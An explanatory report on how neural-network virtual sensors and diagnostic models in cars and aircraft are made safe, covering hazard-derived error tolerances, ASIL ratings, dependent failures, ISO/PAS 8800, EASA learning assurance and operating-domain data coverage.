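# Neural networks as virtual sensors and onboard diagnostic models: how their safety is assured

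## What neural virtual sensors and onboard diagnostic models do

A virtual sensor is software that estimates an unmeasured quantity, such as the temperature inside a spinning rotor, from physical sensors' signals. Engine and motor controllers have used such estimates for decades. For most of that time the estimates came from stored tables and physical equations, but a growing number now come from neural networks. These networks are functions with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, which an optimisation procedure sets so that the function reproduces recorded examples. Carmakers also use neural networks for onboard diagnosis, which checks for failed or worn parts while the vehicle is in use.

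In fuel injection, for example, an engine controller commands an injector to spray a certain amount of fuel, but no sensor measures how much comes out. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that estimates this amount from two sensors. One supplies a series of readings over the injection interval, and the other supplies a single value because its signal barely changes in that time. The network has only one hidden layer of 32 units because it has to fit in an engine controller. On 1,000 test examples, its estimates differed from the true quantity by 6.6% on average.

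An engineer could build an *observer* for the same job, which is an estimator that starts from a physical model and corrects its estimates with measurements. Here it would use equations for the flow through the injector to predict the first sensor's reading, then adjust its estimate when the actual reading differs. The difference between a measured signal and a model's prediction of it is a *residual*. Observers use residuals to correct their estimates, and diagnostic software uses them as evidence that a part no longer behaves as it should.

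Suppose the controller acts on a fuel estimate that is too low. It lengthens the next injection, the engine receives more fuel than it needs, and both sensor signals change, so the network's last error affects its next input. This is a *closed loop*, in which a controller acts on an estimate and its action changes what the estimator receives next. An error that would be harmless on a dashboard display can grow in a closed loop, or the loop can damp it out. The network's accuracy on recorded data is not enough to predict which will happen.

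### Three uses on board

The simplest use is to replace or back up a physical sensor. Dumarey, an engine-control supplier, reports in *Virtual sensor using Artificial Intelligence* that it has replaced some of its older empirical models with a neural network that estimates engine torque. Backing up a sensor matters because the law on onboard diagnostics requires plausibility checks, and the software can compare the computed value with the measured one.

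Networks can also model the plant, meaning the machine under control. A plant model predicts what the machine will do after a given command, so a controller can try several commands on the model before it issues one, or retune itself as the machine changes. Onboard examples of this use are harder to find. The closest early automotive case is a Ford research project described in *Neural Network Application to Diagnostics* (1990), which covers both fault diagnosis in powertrains and adaptive control of a vehicle's suspension.

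Diagnosis has the longest production record of these uses. The 2005 Aston Martin DB9 used a neural network to monitor the crankshaft's rotation for misfires, in which a cylinder fails to burn its charge. *Aston Martin DB9 is High-Tech Under the Hood* (Thomas, 2004), a company account from Ford, reports that once the number of misfires passed a set limit, the system switched on the warning light and shut down the cylinder, because continued misfiring can melt the catalytic converter. A diagnostic model may therefore also control an actuator, and its errors then affect the engine's operation as well as its repair. Predicting wear is a variant of the same task over a longer timescale, in which the model estimates how much operating time a part such as a bearing has left.

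### Tables, equations and Kalman filters

The older methods matter for assurance because each of them leaves something an engineer can open and read.

A lookup table stores values measured or chosen at grid points, such as combinations of engine speed and load, and the software interpolates between them. The engineer can inspect every cell, check where its value came from, and easily see whether values jump between neighbouring cells. But with 20 grid points per input, a table with two inputs has 400 cells and one with four has 160,000, which is too many to fill by measurement.

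Physical equations replace the grid with a few parameters that have units and meanings. The misfire monitor that Ford (2014) documented for its 2015 models shows how much equations and tables can do together. The software times the teeth of a wheel on the crankshaft as they pass a sensor and uses these times to compute how strongly each cylinder accelerates the shaft. It subtracts the median acceleration over a full engine cycle to remove changes in overall speed. It counts a misfire when a cylinder's acceleration falls too far below that median, and every 200 revolutions it compares the misfire rate with a limit from a table of speed and load. Ford set that limit to keep the catalyst below a damaging temperature, about 900 or 980 °C depending on its coating. The correction for a badly cut wheel uses the fact that the angles between the teeth must add up to 360 degrees. An engineer who doubts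 a result can recompute it step by step and find the step that went wrong.

The Kalman filter is the standard observer. Šabanovič, Kojis and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of a Neural Network-Based Virtual Sensor for Vehicle Unsprung Mass Relative*, found it behind most earlier work on estimating the motion of a suspension. At each time step the filter first predicts the state of the system from a physical model, then corrects the prediction:

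$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K_k\,(z_k - H\hat{x}_k^-)$$

Here $\hat{x}_k^-$ is the predicted state, $z_k$ is the new measurement, and $H\hat{x}_k^-$ is the measurement predicted from that state, so the bracketed term is the residual. The gain $K_k$ sets how much of the residual the filter adds to the prediction, and the filter computes it from stated assumptions about sensor noise and model error. Engineers can inspect all of these. The residuals also provide a continuous test of the assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the residuals scatter around zero with a spread that the filter can calculate in advance. A lasting offset shows that the model or the sensor is wrong.

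The older methods can still be inaccurate. Šabanovič and colleagues warn that a mismatch between a mathematical model and the real system can make a virtual sensor badly wrong. With these methods, though, the engineer has a place to look for the cause.

### How engineers train a network, and why they choose one

A virtual sensor is trained using measurements from a real sensor that the final product will lack. COMPREDICT, a developer of virtual sensors, states that building and validating one requires a high-precision reference signal, usually from specialised hardware. Engineers fit the reference sensor to a test engine or vehicle and record its signal together with the ordinary signals at many operating points. For example, Chouhan, Bulandani and colleagues (2026) planned a set of test points for a 125 cc engine and recorded torque and exhaust temperatures across its operating range (*AI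 Based Models as Virtual Sensors to Replace Real Sensors*).

The result is a list of pairs: inputs $x_i$ and true value $y_i$. A network of the kind that Wong and colleagues used computes

$$f(x) = w_2^\top \max(0,\; W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ combines the inputs into 32 sums, the maximum sets negative sums to zero, and $w_2$ adds up what remains. Training is regression, like fitting a line through points. The optimiser adjusts $W_1$, $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$ to reduce the mean of $(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ over the training pairs, 20,000 of them in the fuel example. With 100 inputs, such a network has 3,265 adjustable numbers, fewer than many lookup tables, but no single number corresponds to an operating point or a physical property.

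Rastogi and Saini (2017), in *Virtual Sensor Modelling using Neural Networks with Coefficient-based Adaptive Weights and Biases*, used this method to estimate the oil pressure of a diesel engine, with support from the engine maker Cummins. They advise choosing the inputs first, using engineering knowledge and statistics. They tried hidden layers of 2 to 50 units and reported that every estimate came within 1% of the measured pressure. That figure probably overstates the network's accuracy, because they alternated samples between the training, validation and test sets. If the samples come from a continuous recording, almost every test sample is nearly identical to one in the training set, so the test is weak evidence of how well the network would work on a different engine or a colder morning.

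Cost is the reason makers mention most for using virtual sensors. MathWorks' *Mercedes-Benz Simulates Hardware Sensors with Deep Neural Networks* describes the usual pattern, in which development cars carry many sensors that the maker removes before production to save money, and software can replace some of them, such as a piston pressure sensor. Sonatus, a software vendor, says a virtual sensor for headlight levelling saves up to $20 per vehicle, which would be up to $20 million over a million cars. Another reason is lack of space. Rastogi and Saini point out that some parts of an engine have no room for a sensor unless the designers change the engine around it.

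Some quantities can hardly be measured with a production sensor at a reasonable price. The rotor of an electric motor spins inside the stator, and Paderborn University's *Temperature Estimation of Vital Components in Electric Motors Using Machine Learning* calls measuring its temperature technically and economically infeasible. The temperature matters because excessive heat can permanently demagnetise the rotor's magnets. A controller with a poor estimate must keep a wide margin and hold back power that the motor could safely deliver, so a more accurate estimate improves performance.

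Networks are also attractive where engineers have the measurements but cannot easily write down the physics. *Machine Learning for Misfire Detection in a Dynamic Skip Fire Engine* trains a network to detect misfires in engines that deliberately leave cylinders unfired to save fuel. The crankshaft's acceleration in these engines may change abruptly whenever the firing sequence changes, which disrupts the usual detection methods. A network can also take in signals that no existing equation relates to the quantity being estimated. Šabanovič and colleagues estimated the vertical speeds of a car's four wheels relative to its body from 14 other signals, though only in simulation.

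### Products and demonstrations

Ford presented the DB9's misfire detector as the first neural network in an engine control module. According to Thomas, the cylinders of the car's V-12 fire so quickly one after another that conventional computing could not meet the legal requirements for misfire detection. The engineers drove a car under as many conditions as they could, forced every kind of misfire, and trained the network on the recordings. They held back about 30% of the data for a first test and collected new data from a different vehicle for the final test. Testing on a different vehicle is a much stronger check than testing on samples interleaved with the training data. The network ran on a separate chip that cost about $5. Two years later, *Misfire Detection Including Confidence Indicators Using a Hardware Neural Network* (Kirkham and Cambio, 2006) described a version for a series-production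 engine that attached a measure of confidence to each decision.

Ford's engineers said in 2004 that they were extending the technique to mainstream V-8 and V-10 engines, but the misfire section of Ford's diagnostic document from a decade later lists two monitors, both hand-designed algorithms of the kind described above. It states that software now does all the processing except on some vehicle lines with older control modules. One of the two monitors covers the full legal range on engines with eight and ten cylinders, although Ford does not claim this for twelve. More frequent crankshaft readings and better filters had evidently made a neural network unnecessary on the V-8s and V-10s, where one had seemed to be needed.

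Current evidence of production use comes mainly from suppliers. Dumarey says its neural torque sensor is in customers' vehicles, but doesn't name the customers or give a date. The supplier ZF sells a temperature estimator for electric motors called TempAI. *ZF deploys AI for temperature monitoring in electric motors* (electrive, July 2025) reported that it was ready for series production, and by May 2026 *Greater Reliability and Efficiency Through AI* (Szarowski, 2026), on ZF's own site, described it as in series production. ZF claims that TempAI improves forecast accuracy by over 15% on existing control units. It also says its platform generates "physically based models" from measurement data, so TempAI may not be a neural network in the sense used here, or may be only partly one.

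Other recent work does not extend to cars on the road. Chouhan and colleagues converted their torque and exhaust-temperature models into code for an engine controller, showing that such models can fit on one. The Mercedes-Benz account describes a workflow for putting networks on small processors and names no production car. Desnouvaux, Bahrouni and colleagues propose an estimator of a car's pitch angle to level its headlights, in time for a regulation that takes effect in 2027. Neural estimators have been on the road since the DB9, but little has been published about how they behave there.

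### Why assurance is hard

Ford can explain that its misfire limit keeps the catalyst below a stated temperature. A trained network contains no rule that can be explained this way. *Detection of Engine Misfire Events using an Artificial Neural Network* (2004) presents it as an advantage that developers need only recordings with known misfires, and no analytical method. The recordings and the formula that training minimises then become the working specification. If the recordings contain no cold start at high altitude, nothing in training directs the network towards correct behaviour in those conditions. The formula also affects how errors are distributed. In the fuel example, the average error was 6.6%, but it was about 16% for the smallest fifth of the range and 2.5% for the largest. This is probably because squared error counts an error of a given size equally across the range, although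 it is a larger share of a small injection. The pattern happened to suit that application, where large injections mattered more.

A second difficulty is that a network can make large errors even when every wire, sensor and processor works to specification. Conventional safety engineering deals with the ways a part can break, such as a loose wire, a stuck reading or a drifting signal. Ford's monitor checks for such faults by counting the tooth readings for each cylinder and storing a trouble code when the number is wrong. But a network can also fail because its fitted function is inaccurate for a certain combination of readings. Wong and colleagues showed that such combinations can be very close to the original readings. Disturbances within the assumed sensor noise, chosen to do the most damage, raised the average error to almost 44%.

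Once the car is in service, the reference sensor is gone. If a network models a signal that the car still measures, the software can calculate the residual, which is the difference between each reading and the network's estimate, and detect when the two diverge. This check isn't possible for a virtual sensor that estimates an unmeasured quantity. Engineers can compare its output with a cruder physical estimate or reject changes that are too fast to be real, but an error that grows slowly may pass both checks. If a rotor runs 20 degrees hotter than the network's estimate, the car has no thermometer that would reveal the error, and the first physical sign may be that the magnets have lost their strength.

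## Deriving the safety requirement: the role of the estimate, its allowed error and the standards

Whether a 20-degree error in estimated rotor temperature is dangerous depends on how much heat the magnets can withstand and what the controller does with the estimate, so test errors alone are not enough to judge safety. Safety engineers therefore start with the harm a wrong estimate could cause and work back to an *error tolerance*, which is the largest error allowed, and the longest time it may last, before the system can become unsafe.

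### From a hazard to a limit on the error

Battery charge is a good example because researchers at the Swedish institute RISE have published an analysis of part of its hazard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that uses voltage, current and temperature to estimate an electric car's state of charge, the percentage of battery capacity that remains.

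The analysis begins with events that can hurt people, the most severe of which here is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment. Overcharging can cause this by overheating the cells, decomposing the electrolyte and, in extreme cases, starting thermal runaway, in which the heat sustains itself. A charger overcharges the battery when the estimate is lower than the true charge, so the hazardous error is an underestimate. An overestimate can let the battery discharge too deeply or leave the driver short of range, and these events need their own error limit.

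Next the engineer asks how the estimate could become too low. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, lists typical failure modes for sensors, and Skoglund and colleagues apply the list to the network's output. The output can leave its valid range, be off by a constant amount, oscillate, or stick at a plausible value. Sticking is particularly dangerous during charging, because the true charge rises while the estimate stays the same.

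Skoglund and colleagues identify the direction of the error but give no figure for its size or duration. A simplified calculation with invented round numbers shows how an engineer could get them. Let the charger stop when the estimate reaches $S_{\text{stop}}$, and let the cells stay safe up to a true charge of $S_{\max}$. If the estimate is always $e$ points too low, the charger stops at a true charge of $S_{\text{stop}}+e$. If a larger error appears just before that moment and lasts for a time $t$, a charger working at rate $r$ adds up to $rt$ more. The battery stays safe if

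$$S_{\text{stop}} + e + r\,t \le S_{\max}$$

With a stop at 90% and a safe limit of 100%, there are 10 points to divide between $e$ and $rt$. The engineer might allow a lasting underestimate of 6 points. At a rate of 2 points per minute, the remaining 4 points leave two minutes to detect any larger underestimate and disconnect the charger. The requirement is then that, while the car is charging, the estimate shall not be more than 6 points below the true charge for longer than two minutes.

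These numbers depend on the whole system. A charger working at half the rate would allow four minutes with the same network. If the network cannot keep its error within 6 points, the designers can stop charging at 88% instead, which widens the tolerance but reduces the vehicle's range. Skoglund and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as a normal part of development, because suitable data may be hard to find or the network may not generalise to new conditions.

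Average accuracy is a poor test of such a requirement. A network could have a root-mean-square error of only 2 points if it underestimated by 10 points in one sample out of every 25 and was exactly right in the rest. All of the bad samples could fall in the last minutes of charging.

For quantities that change faster, the derivation requires a model of the machine, because the controller's reaction to an error can enlarge that error within milliseconds. The 3-degree tolerance in the rotor-position case discussed later comes from such an analysis.

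### The same estimate in three roles

ISO 26262 sets the required rigour according to the hazardous event. Engineers rate how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure could cause them (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, with 10 giving ASIL D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Every requirement that prevents the event inherits its ASIL, so the same network can need very different evidence depending on where it is used.

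When the charge estimate is only advisory, the dashboard shows it as remaining range. A wrong value may strand the driver, but the driver can often notice that the range is falling oddly fast, so the rating will usually be low. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, documents the same reasoning in aviation. It describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) placed the network at design assurance level D, the second lowest of aviation's five levels, because the pilot always decides whether to follow the recommendation. This reasoning only works if the person has a realistic chance to notice an error. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned that placing a human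 "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

When the estimate is used as a control input, it determines when the charger stops, and no person can catch an error before it takes effect. The network is then assigned the ASIL of the overcharging event unless another part of the system prevents overcharging.

A safety check uses the network's estimate to test another estimate, such as the charge that conventional software computes by adding up the current. If the check misses an error, harm follows only when the main estimate has also failed. If it raises a false alarm, the vehicle may shut down something that was working, and a sudden loss of drive power on a motorway can itself be a hazardous event. The requirement therefore needs to limit both missed errors and false alarms. The same applies to a misfire detector that can shut down a cylinder, like the one in the Aston Martin DB9.

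Designers can also shift the strictest requirements away from the network. A common pattern puts a simple monitor beside a complex component to block any output outside a safe range. Engineers then develop the monitor to a high integrity level, which is feasible because it is simple. Skoglund and colleagues use this pattern for the charge estimator, but note that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements. They assigned each of the standard's measures for sensors to the monitor or the network, and several stayed with the network, including the detection of stuck and oscillating outputs.

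### When a sensor and its backup fail together

Adding a second channel appears to improve safety greatly. If a pressure sensor and the virtual sensor that backs it up each fail at a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail within one hour is about $10^{-4}\times10^{-4}=10^{-8}$.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. With $p$ for the probability that one channel fails in the hour and $\beta$ for the shared fraction,

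$$P \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2 = 5\times10^{-6} + 9\times10^{-9} \approx 5\times10^{-6}$$

That is 500 times the independent figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared term, so making the network itself ten times more reliable would hardly change the total. The shared fraction would have to fall to about 0.01% for the two terms to be equal. No one can demonstrate a fraction that small by estimating it, so the engineer has to find and remove the shared causes one by one.

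ISO 26262 calls these *dependent failures*. They include common-cause failures, where one event disables both channels, and cascading failures, where one channel's failure causes the other to fail. Virtual sensors are exposed to both. The pressure sensor and the network's input sensors may share a 5-volt supply or an analogue-to-digital converter. If the supply voltage drops, all the readings shift together, and the network may compute a wrong pressure that agrees with the pressure sensor's wrong reading. If the network also takes recent values from the pressure sensor as an input, a slow drift in that sensor makes the estimate drift too.

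Training can create a dependence that no wiring diagram shows. Suppose the engineers trained the network against a reference sensor of the same design as the production sensor, and that this design reads 5% low when hot. The network learns the same error, so the two channels agree and the residual stays near zero even though both are wrong. The same thing can happen when a physical model and a network are both fitted to recordings that lack a certain condition.

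The battery design contains a shared input of this kind. The network reads voltage, current and temperature, and the monitor reads voltage and temperature. Skoglund and colleagues forced single bits of each input to a fixed value and compared the network's estimates with those from the original data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors. The researchers conclude that a monitor should detect such faults, but leave its evaluation to future work. If the monitor only checks whether the received voltage lies in a safe range, a voltage stuck at a plausible value could cause errors in both channels at once. A separate cut-off circuit with its own voltage measurement would remove this shared dependence.

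It also matters how long a failed backup can go unnoticed while the main sensor works. If no test would reveal the failure for 100 hours, the probability that the backup has failed rises towards $10^{-2}$ by the end of that period. The probability that the main sensor then fails in the next hour with no working backup is about $10^{-6}$, even if the two share no cause of failure. Frequent self-tests can shorten the period, but they have to exercise the network's inputs as well as its processor.

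These calculations need care when one channel is a network, because a rate per hour describes parts that fail at random. The limits in ISO 26262, such as $10^{-8}$ per hour for ASIL D, apply to random hardware failures. *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (O'Brien, 2025), a set of slides from the certification company exida, describes a consensus that engineers analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. If a fixed network gives a wrong answer for certain inputs, it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives them. It has a failure rate only in the sense that those inputs occur at some rate on the road. Demonstrating a figure like $10^{-4}$ takes tests designed for rare failures, which belong to the next stage of the work.

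### What the three automotive standards cover

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including random hardware faults, such as a broken wire or a flipped bit in the stored weights, and systematic faults, such as a scaling error in the code. For a virtual sensor, it requires the hazard analysis and ASIL described above. Developers must then divide each safety requirement among the parts of the system, trace it down to hardware and code, and test that the safety mechanisms react in time.

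The tracing stops at the trained network. O'Brien lists seven conventional software checks that do not directly apply to typical AI models, including static analysis, unit testing and testing at internal interfaces. Code coverage shows the problem most clearly. In ordinary software, code that no test has executed may reveal an unintended function. In a neural network, every input exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. That result does not show how the network behaves on other inputs.

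ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality, addresses hazards that arise without a fault because the design performs too poorly or the specification has a gap. The developer looks for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which such a weakness leads to hazardous behaviour, and then changes the function or restricts its use. A network that underestimates the charge of a cold battery while all its sensors are working has this kind of weakness.

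However, the formal scope of ISO 21448 is narrower than the idea behind it. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings, as in emergency braking and driving automation. An engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance falls outside ISO 21448 but inside ISO/PAS 8800. Most virtual sensors in engines, motors and batteries therefore fall under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, while an estimate of road grip used for emergency braking could fall under all three standards.

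ISO/PAS 8800 extends both older standards' treatment of malfunctions and insufficient performance to AI elements. Developers must derive requirements for the AI system, define the range of inputs it has to handle, specify and verify the datasets, analyse the errors found in testing, and keep checking safety in operation. The draft excludes vehicle-level hazard analysis, so a team must take its tolerance for error in the state-of-charge estimate from the analysis under ISO 26262. The draft also sets no detailed process or product criteria for acceptable residual risk, which ISO considers impossible across so many applications, so each project has to justify the residual risk it accepts.

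This openness leaves room for new methods but makes compliance hard to judge. In September 2025, O'Brien assessed that the industry had not yet agreed how to meet the requirements, including how to show that the risk from AI is acceptably low. Two suppliers could follow the same document and produce evidence of very different strength.

Established rules still cover much of a neural virtual sensor. Skoglund and colleagues describe a division in which ISO 26262 continues to apply to the vehicle function as a whole, all conventional parts, and components inside the AI system that are not AI models, such as code that filters the inputs. The ISO/PAS 8800 process applies to the AI system as a whole and to the trained model with its weights. In the battery example, engineers can use established methods to test the voltage sensor, the conversion of its signal and the monitor. They can also check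 that the processor multiplies the weights and inputs correctly, but this doesn't show whether the trained network's estimates are right.

### Assembling the argument

The evidence must be organized into an *assurance argument*, a structured set of claims, each supported by narrower claims, test results or stated assumptions. The ISO draft includes an argument pattern for supervised learning, the kind of training from recorded examples used for virtual sensors. It also includes *assurance claim points*, where the author must justify why an assumption holds or why a piece of evidence can be trusted.

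For the battery, the top claim is that an error in the charge estimate will not lead to hazardous overcharging. With the invented figures above, it could rest on five narrower claims:

1. The tolerance is right. Cell tests show that the battery stays safe up to the assumed limit, and the charging rate never exceeds the assumed one.
2. The network stays within 6 points in its *operating domain*, the stated range of conditions and input signals for which the engineers have validated it. Data analysis and tests under ISO/PAS 8800 support this.
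3. The monitor detects larger underestimates and stops the charger within two minutes. Engineers show this by deliberately injecting faults, a standard method under ISO 26262.
4. No single cause can defeat both the network and the monitor. This needs an analysis of dependent failures that covers inputs, power supplies, processors and training data.
5. The car stays inside the operating domain, and the developers learn of it when ageing batteries or new charging habits change the conditions.

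The published case shows how easily such a chain can have gaps. The network that Skoglund and colleagues tested was trained on six discharge cycles, and its developers had found that it performed well at 25 °C. However, the most serious hazard arises while the battery is charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results also illustrate what would happen in charging cycles, and they note that an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge will still be too low when charging starts. Both points are reasonable for a study of how sensor faults affect a network, but in a safety argument the second claim would have no direct evidence from charging, and the third would have none because the monitor had not yet been tested.

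Their results also show why the tests must cover the whole range of charge. A stuck bit in the voltage signal had its largest effect below about 44% charge, and one in the current signal had its largest effect above about 73%. The researchers traced this to how computers store numbers. Forcing a bit to 1 changes nothing if it is already 1, and which bits are already 1 depends on the signal's value at that moment. A test at one level of charge could therefore show no error even if the same fault would cause a large error at another level.

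### The aviation route

Aviation regulators face the same difficulty under a stricter approval system. Conventional avionics software follows DO-178C, a standard accepted in the US and Europe. The aircraft-level analysis assigns each component a design assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would have no effect on safety.

EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and generalizes to new data. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed the concept in a project that began in 2019. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a W. In the usual V-shaped model, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up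 through matching tests. The W adds machine-learning steps between the two arms. Developers derive datasets from the requirements, choose metrics and candidate models, train, and then evaluate a single chosen model on test data not used in training. They convert that model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. A final independent check confirms that they used the data correctly throughout.

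The second verification matters for small onboard networks. Conversion often replaces precise numbers with coarser ones so that a cheap processor can handle them. If that added 1 point of error to the charge estimate after the original tests, it would use up a sixth of the 6-point tolerance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance requires applicants to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. Another objective requires quantifiable limits on how performance may change on unseen data. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins explored formal methods for providing this kind of evidence, using an estimator of remaining bearing life.

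The guidance also sets limits on use. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline from labelled examples, and none in components at level A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying its proposed rules deliberately limit criticality at first and prevent continuous learning in safety-related systems. An engine-temperature estimate whose failure could cause the loss of an aircraft could not be approved under these terms, however good its test results.

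EASA also sorts AI systems by their relationship to a human user, from level 0, which gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision, to level 3, which acts with little or no human involvement. A virtual sensor inside an engine controller does not fit this scale well, because it has no user but its output drives a decision. The severity of its failure is a better guide to the evidence it needs.

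The FAA develops general rules from experience with individual projects. An applicant with a new technology agrees a method of compliance with the agency through an *issue paper*. For its cruise-altitude network, Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, a description of the training data and process, and test results against the requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper that covers the method. Cofer, who co-wrote this account, works for Collins, so it describes the process from the applicant's side.

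In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named six properties for which it expects requirements and evidence: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. For a virtual sensor, these can be written as measurable limits. Sensitivity for the charge estimator, for instance, would be the number of points the estimate moves when the voltage changes by one millivolt.

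ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, is meant to bring the two approaches together. It adopts the W-shaped process and adds a layer for machine learning above the existing software and hardware standards, which stay unchanged. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is worried about timing, because it needs the standard for its own rulemaking, and that the FAA objects to the standard putting more weight on the development process than on evaluating the finished model.

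EASA's concern has proved justified. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December. The other documents are at different stages too:

| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, from 2018. ISO's committee was preparing a third in 2025. |
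| ISO 21448 | First full edition, from 2022. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Out since December 2024, as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard. |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with a publication target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due by mid-2027. |
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposal from 10 November 2025, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA still described it as a proposal in September 2026. |
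| EASA's AI concept paper | Issue 2 dates from March 2024. Comments on the proposed Issue 3 closed on 12 August 2026. |
| FAA guidance | Roadmap from 2024, with approval case by case through issue papers. |

The third edition of ISO 26262 matters most to carmakers, because a model in development now could reach production after that edition is published. Teams should confirm the current edition at the start of a project and again before the final safety assessment. In aviation, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue a second proposal in 2026, but EASA's September account of its AI work lists only the first proposal. The proposed concept paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026), but neither extension changes much for a small network trained offline.

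### Do small, fixed networks need new rules?

Some engineers think that the existing rules are enough. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry speaker, Ford, who sees no need to "reinvent assurance" and would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. ISO's draft also accepts ISO 26262 alone as sufficient for AI technologies to which existing safety standards transfer fully.

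A small, fixed network arguably belongs there. Carmakers have long approved lookup tables under ordinary rules for calibration data, and a network's weights are also numbers fitted to measurements. The weights do not change after release, so the car runs the same network that the engineers tested. Skoglund and colleagues argue that most AI models are too opaque for inspection or formal methods to show that they meet their safety requirements. This applies much less to a network with 32 hidden units, like the one for fuel injection, because mathematical analysis can bound its output over a whole region of inputs.

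Others consider the existing rules insufficient by themselves. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that two aviation working groups, one of them the SAE and EUROCAE committee, reached this conclusion after reviewing current standards. Even the cruise-altitude network, a compact model with low criticality and a pilot to check it, needed an issue paper before the FAA could accept it. The case partly supports both sides, because the existing approval process could handle a neural network, but only after Collins and the FAA had agreed on new kinds of evidence about data and training.

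Reviewers cannot check a network's weights one by one, as they can the cells of a lookup table, so they have to examine the training data and the network's behaviour as a whole. A small network's behaviour is feasible to analyse, but the recordings used to train it can have gaps just as easily as those used for a large one. ISO 26262 or DO-178C already provides what an assessor needs for the code, processor and monitor around a small fixed network. For the network itself, the developer still has to show that the recordings cover the conditions in which the car or aircraft will operate, which neither standard was written to require.

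## Defining the operating conditions and gathering data and test evidence

A developer has to write down the conditions of use before showing that the recordings cover them. A network that estimates battery charge receives only voltage, current and temperature, so the developer has to translate conditions such as climate, road, load and driving style into those signals.

### Stating the operating domain in input signals

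Under EASA's guidance, applicants define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component, and trace the parameters of one to the other. EASA does not prescribe a method, so Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a table with the range and expected distribution of each parameter. The distribution matters because a dataset can cover temperatures from −20 to 50 °C and still have nearly all its samples near 20 °C.

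For the battery-charge estimator, such a table might begin like this, with invented figures:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Range of each input | Cell voltage 2.8 to 4.2 V, temperature −20 to 50 °C |
| Rate of change | Current steps of up to 300 A within 0.1 s |
| Combinations | Charging above 100 A only in cells warmer than 10 °C |
| History | At least 30 s of unbroken readings before the first estimate |
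| Sensor condition | Voltage offset of up to 5 mV |
| Component age | Capacity between 75% and 100% of its original value |
| Range of the estimated quantity | True charge between 5% and 95% |

The table of operating conditions should include component age even though the network has no input for it. Under the same current, an old battery cell's voltage drops further than a new one's, so identical readings can correspond to different levels of charge.

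In *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles*, Schäfke, Ehlers and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how fast a car moves sideways, which matters for stability control but which no production sensor measures. They trained it on data from a compact car and tested it on a van driving in tight circles. The van's lateral velocity reached about 2 m/s, beyond anything in the training data, but the network's estimate levelled off at about 1 m/s, a steady value that looks plausible. Because the car has no sensor for lateral velocity, it cannot check whether the true value is within the permitted range, so the developer has to find input conditions that rule out velocities outside it.

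### Checking how much of the domain the data cover

A simple way to check data coverage is to divide each input's range into bins and count the samples in each combination of bins, or cell. Five inputs with ten bins each give $10^5$ = 100,000 cells, so 20,000 samples can fill at most a fifth of them. Real recordings fill far fewer, because a minute of steady cruising recorded at 50 samples per second produces 3,000 samples that may all fall into a handful of cells.

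The developer can exclude physically impossible combinations of inputs, giving a written reason. For the rest, it is often more practical to check coverage for each pair of inputs than for all inputs together. Five inputs form ten pairs, and if each input is divided into ten ranges, each pair has 100 cells, so 20,000 samples give an average of 200 per cell. But samples that cover every pair can still miss a combination of three conditions, such as a battery that is cold, old and nearly full. The hazard analysis has to identify which of these combinations need their own recordings.

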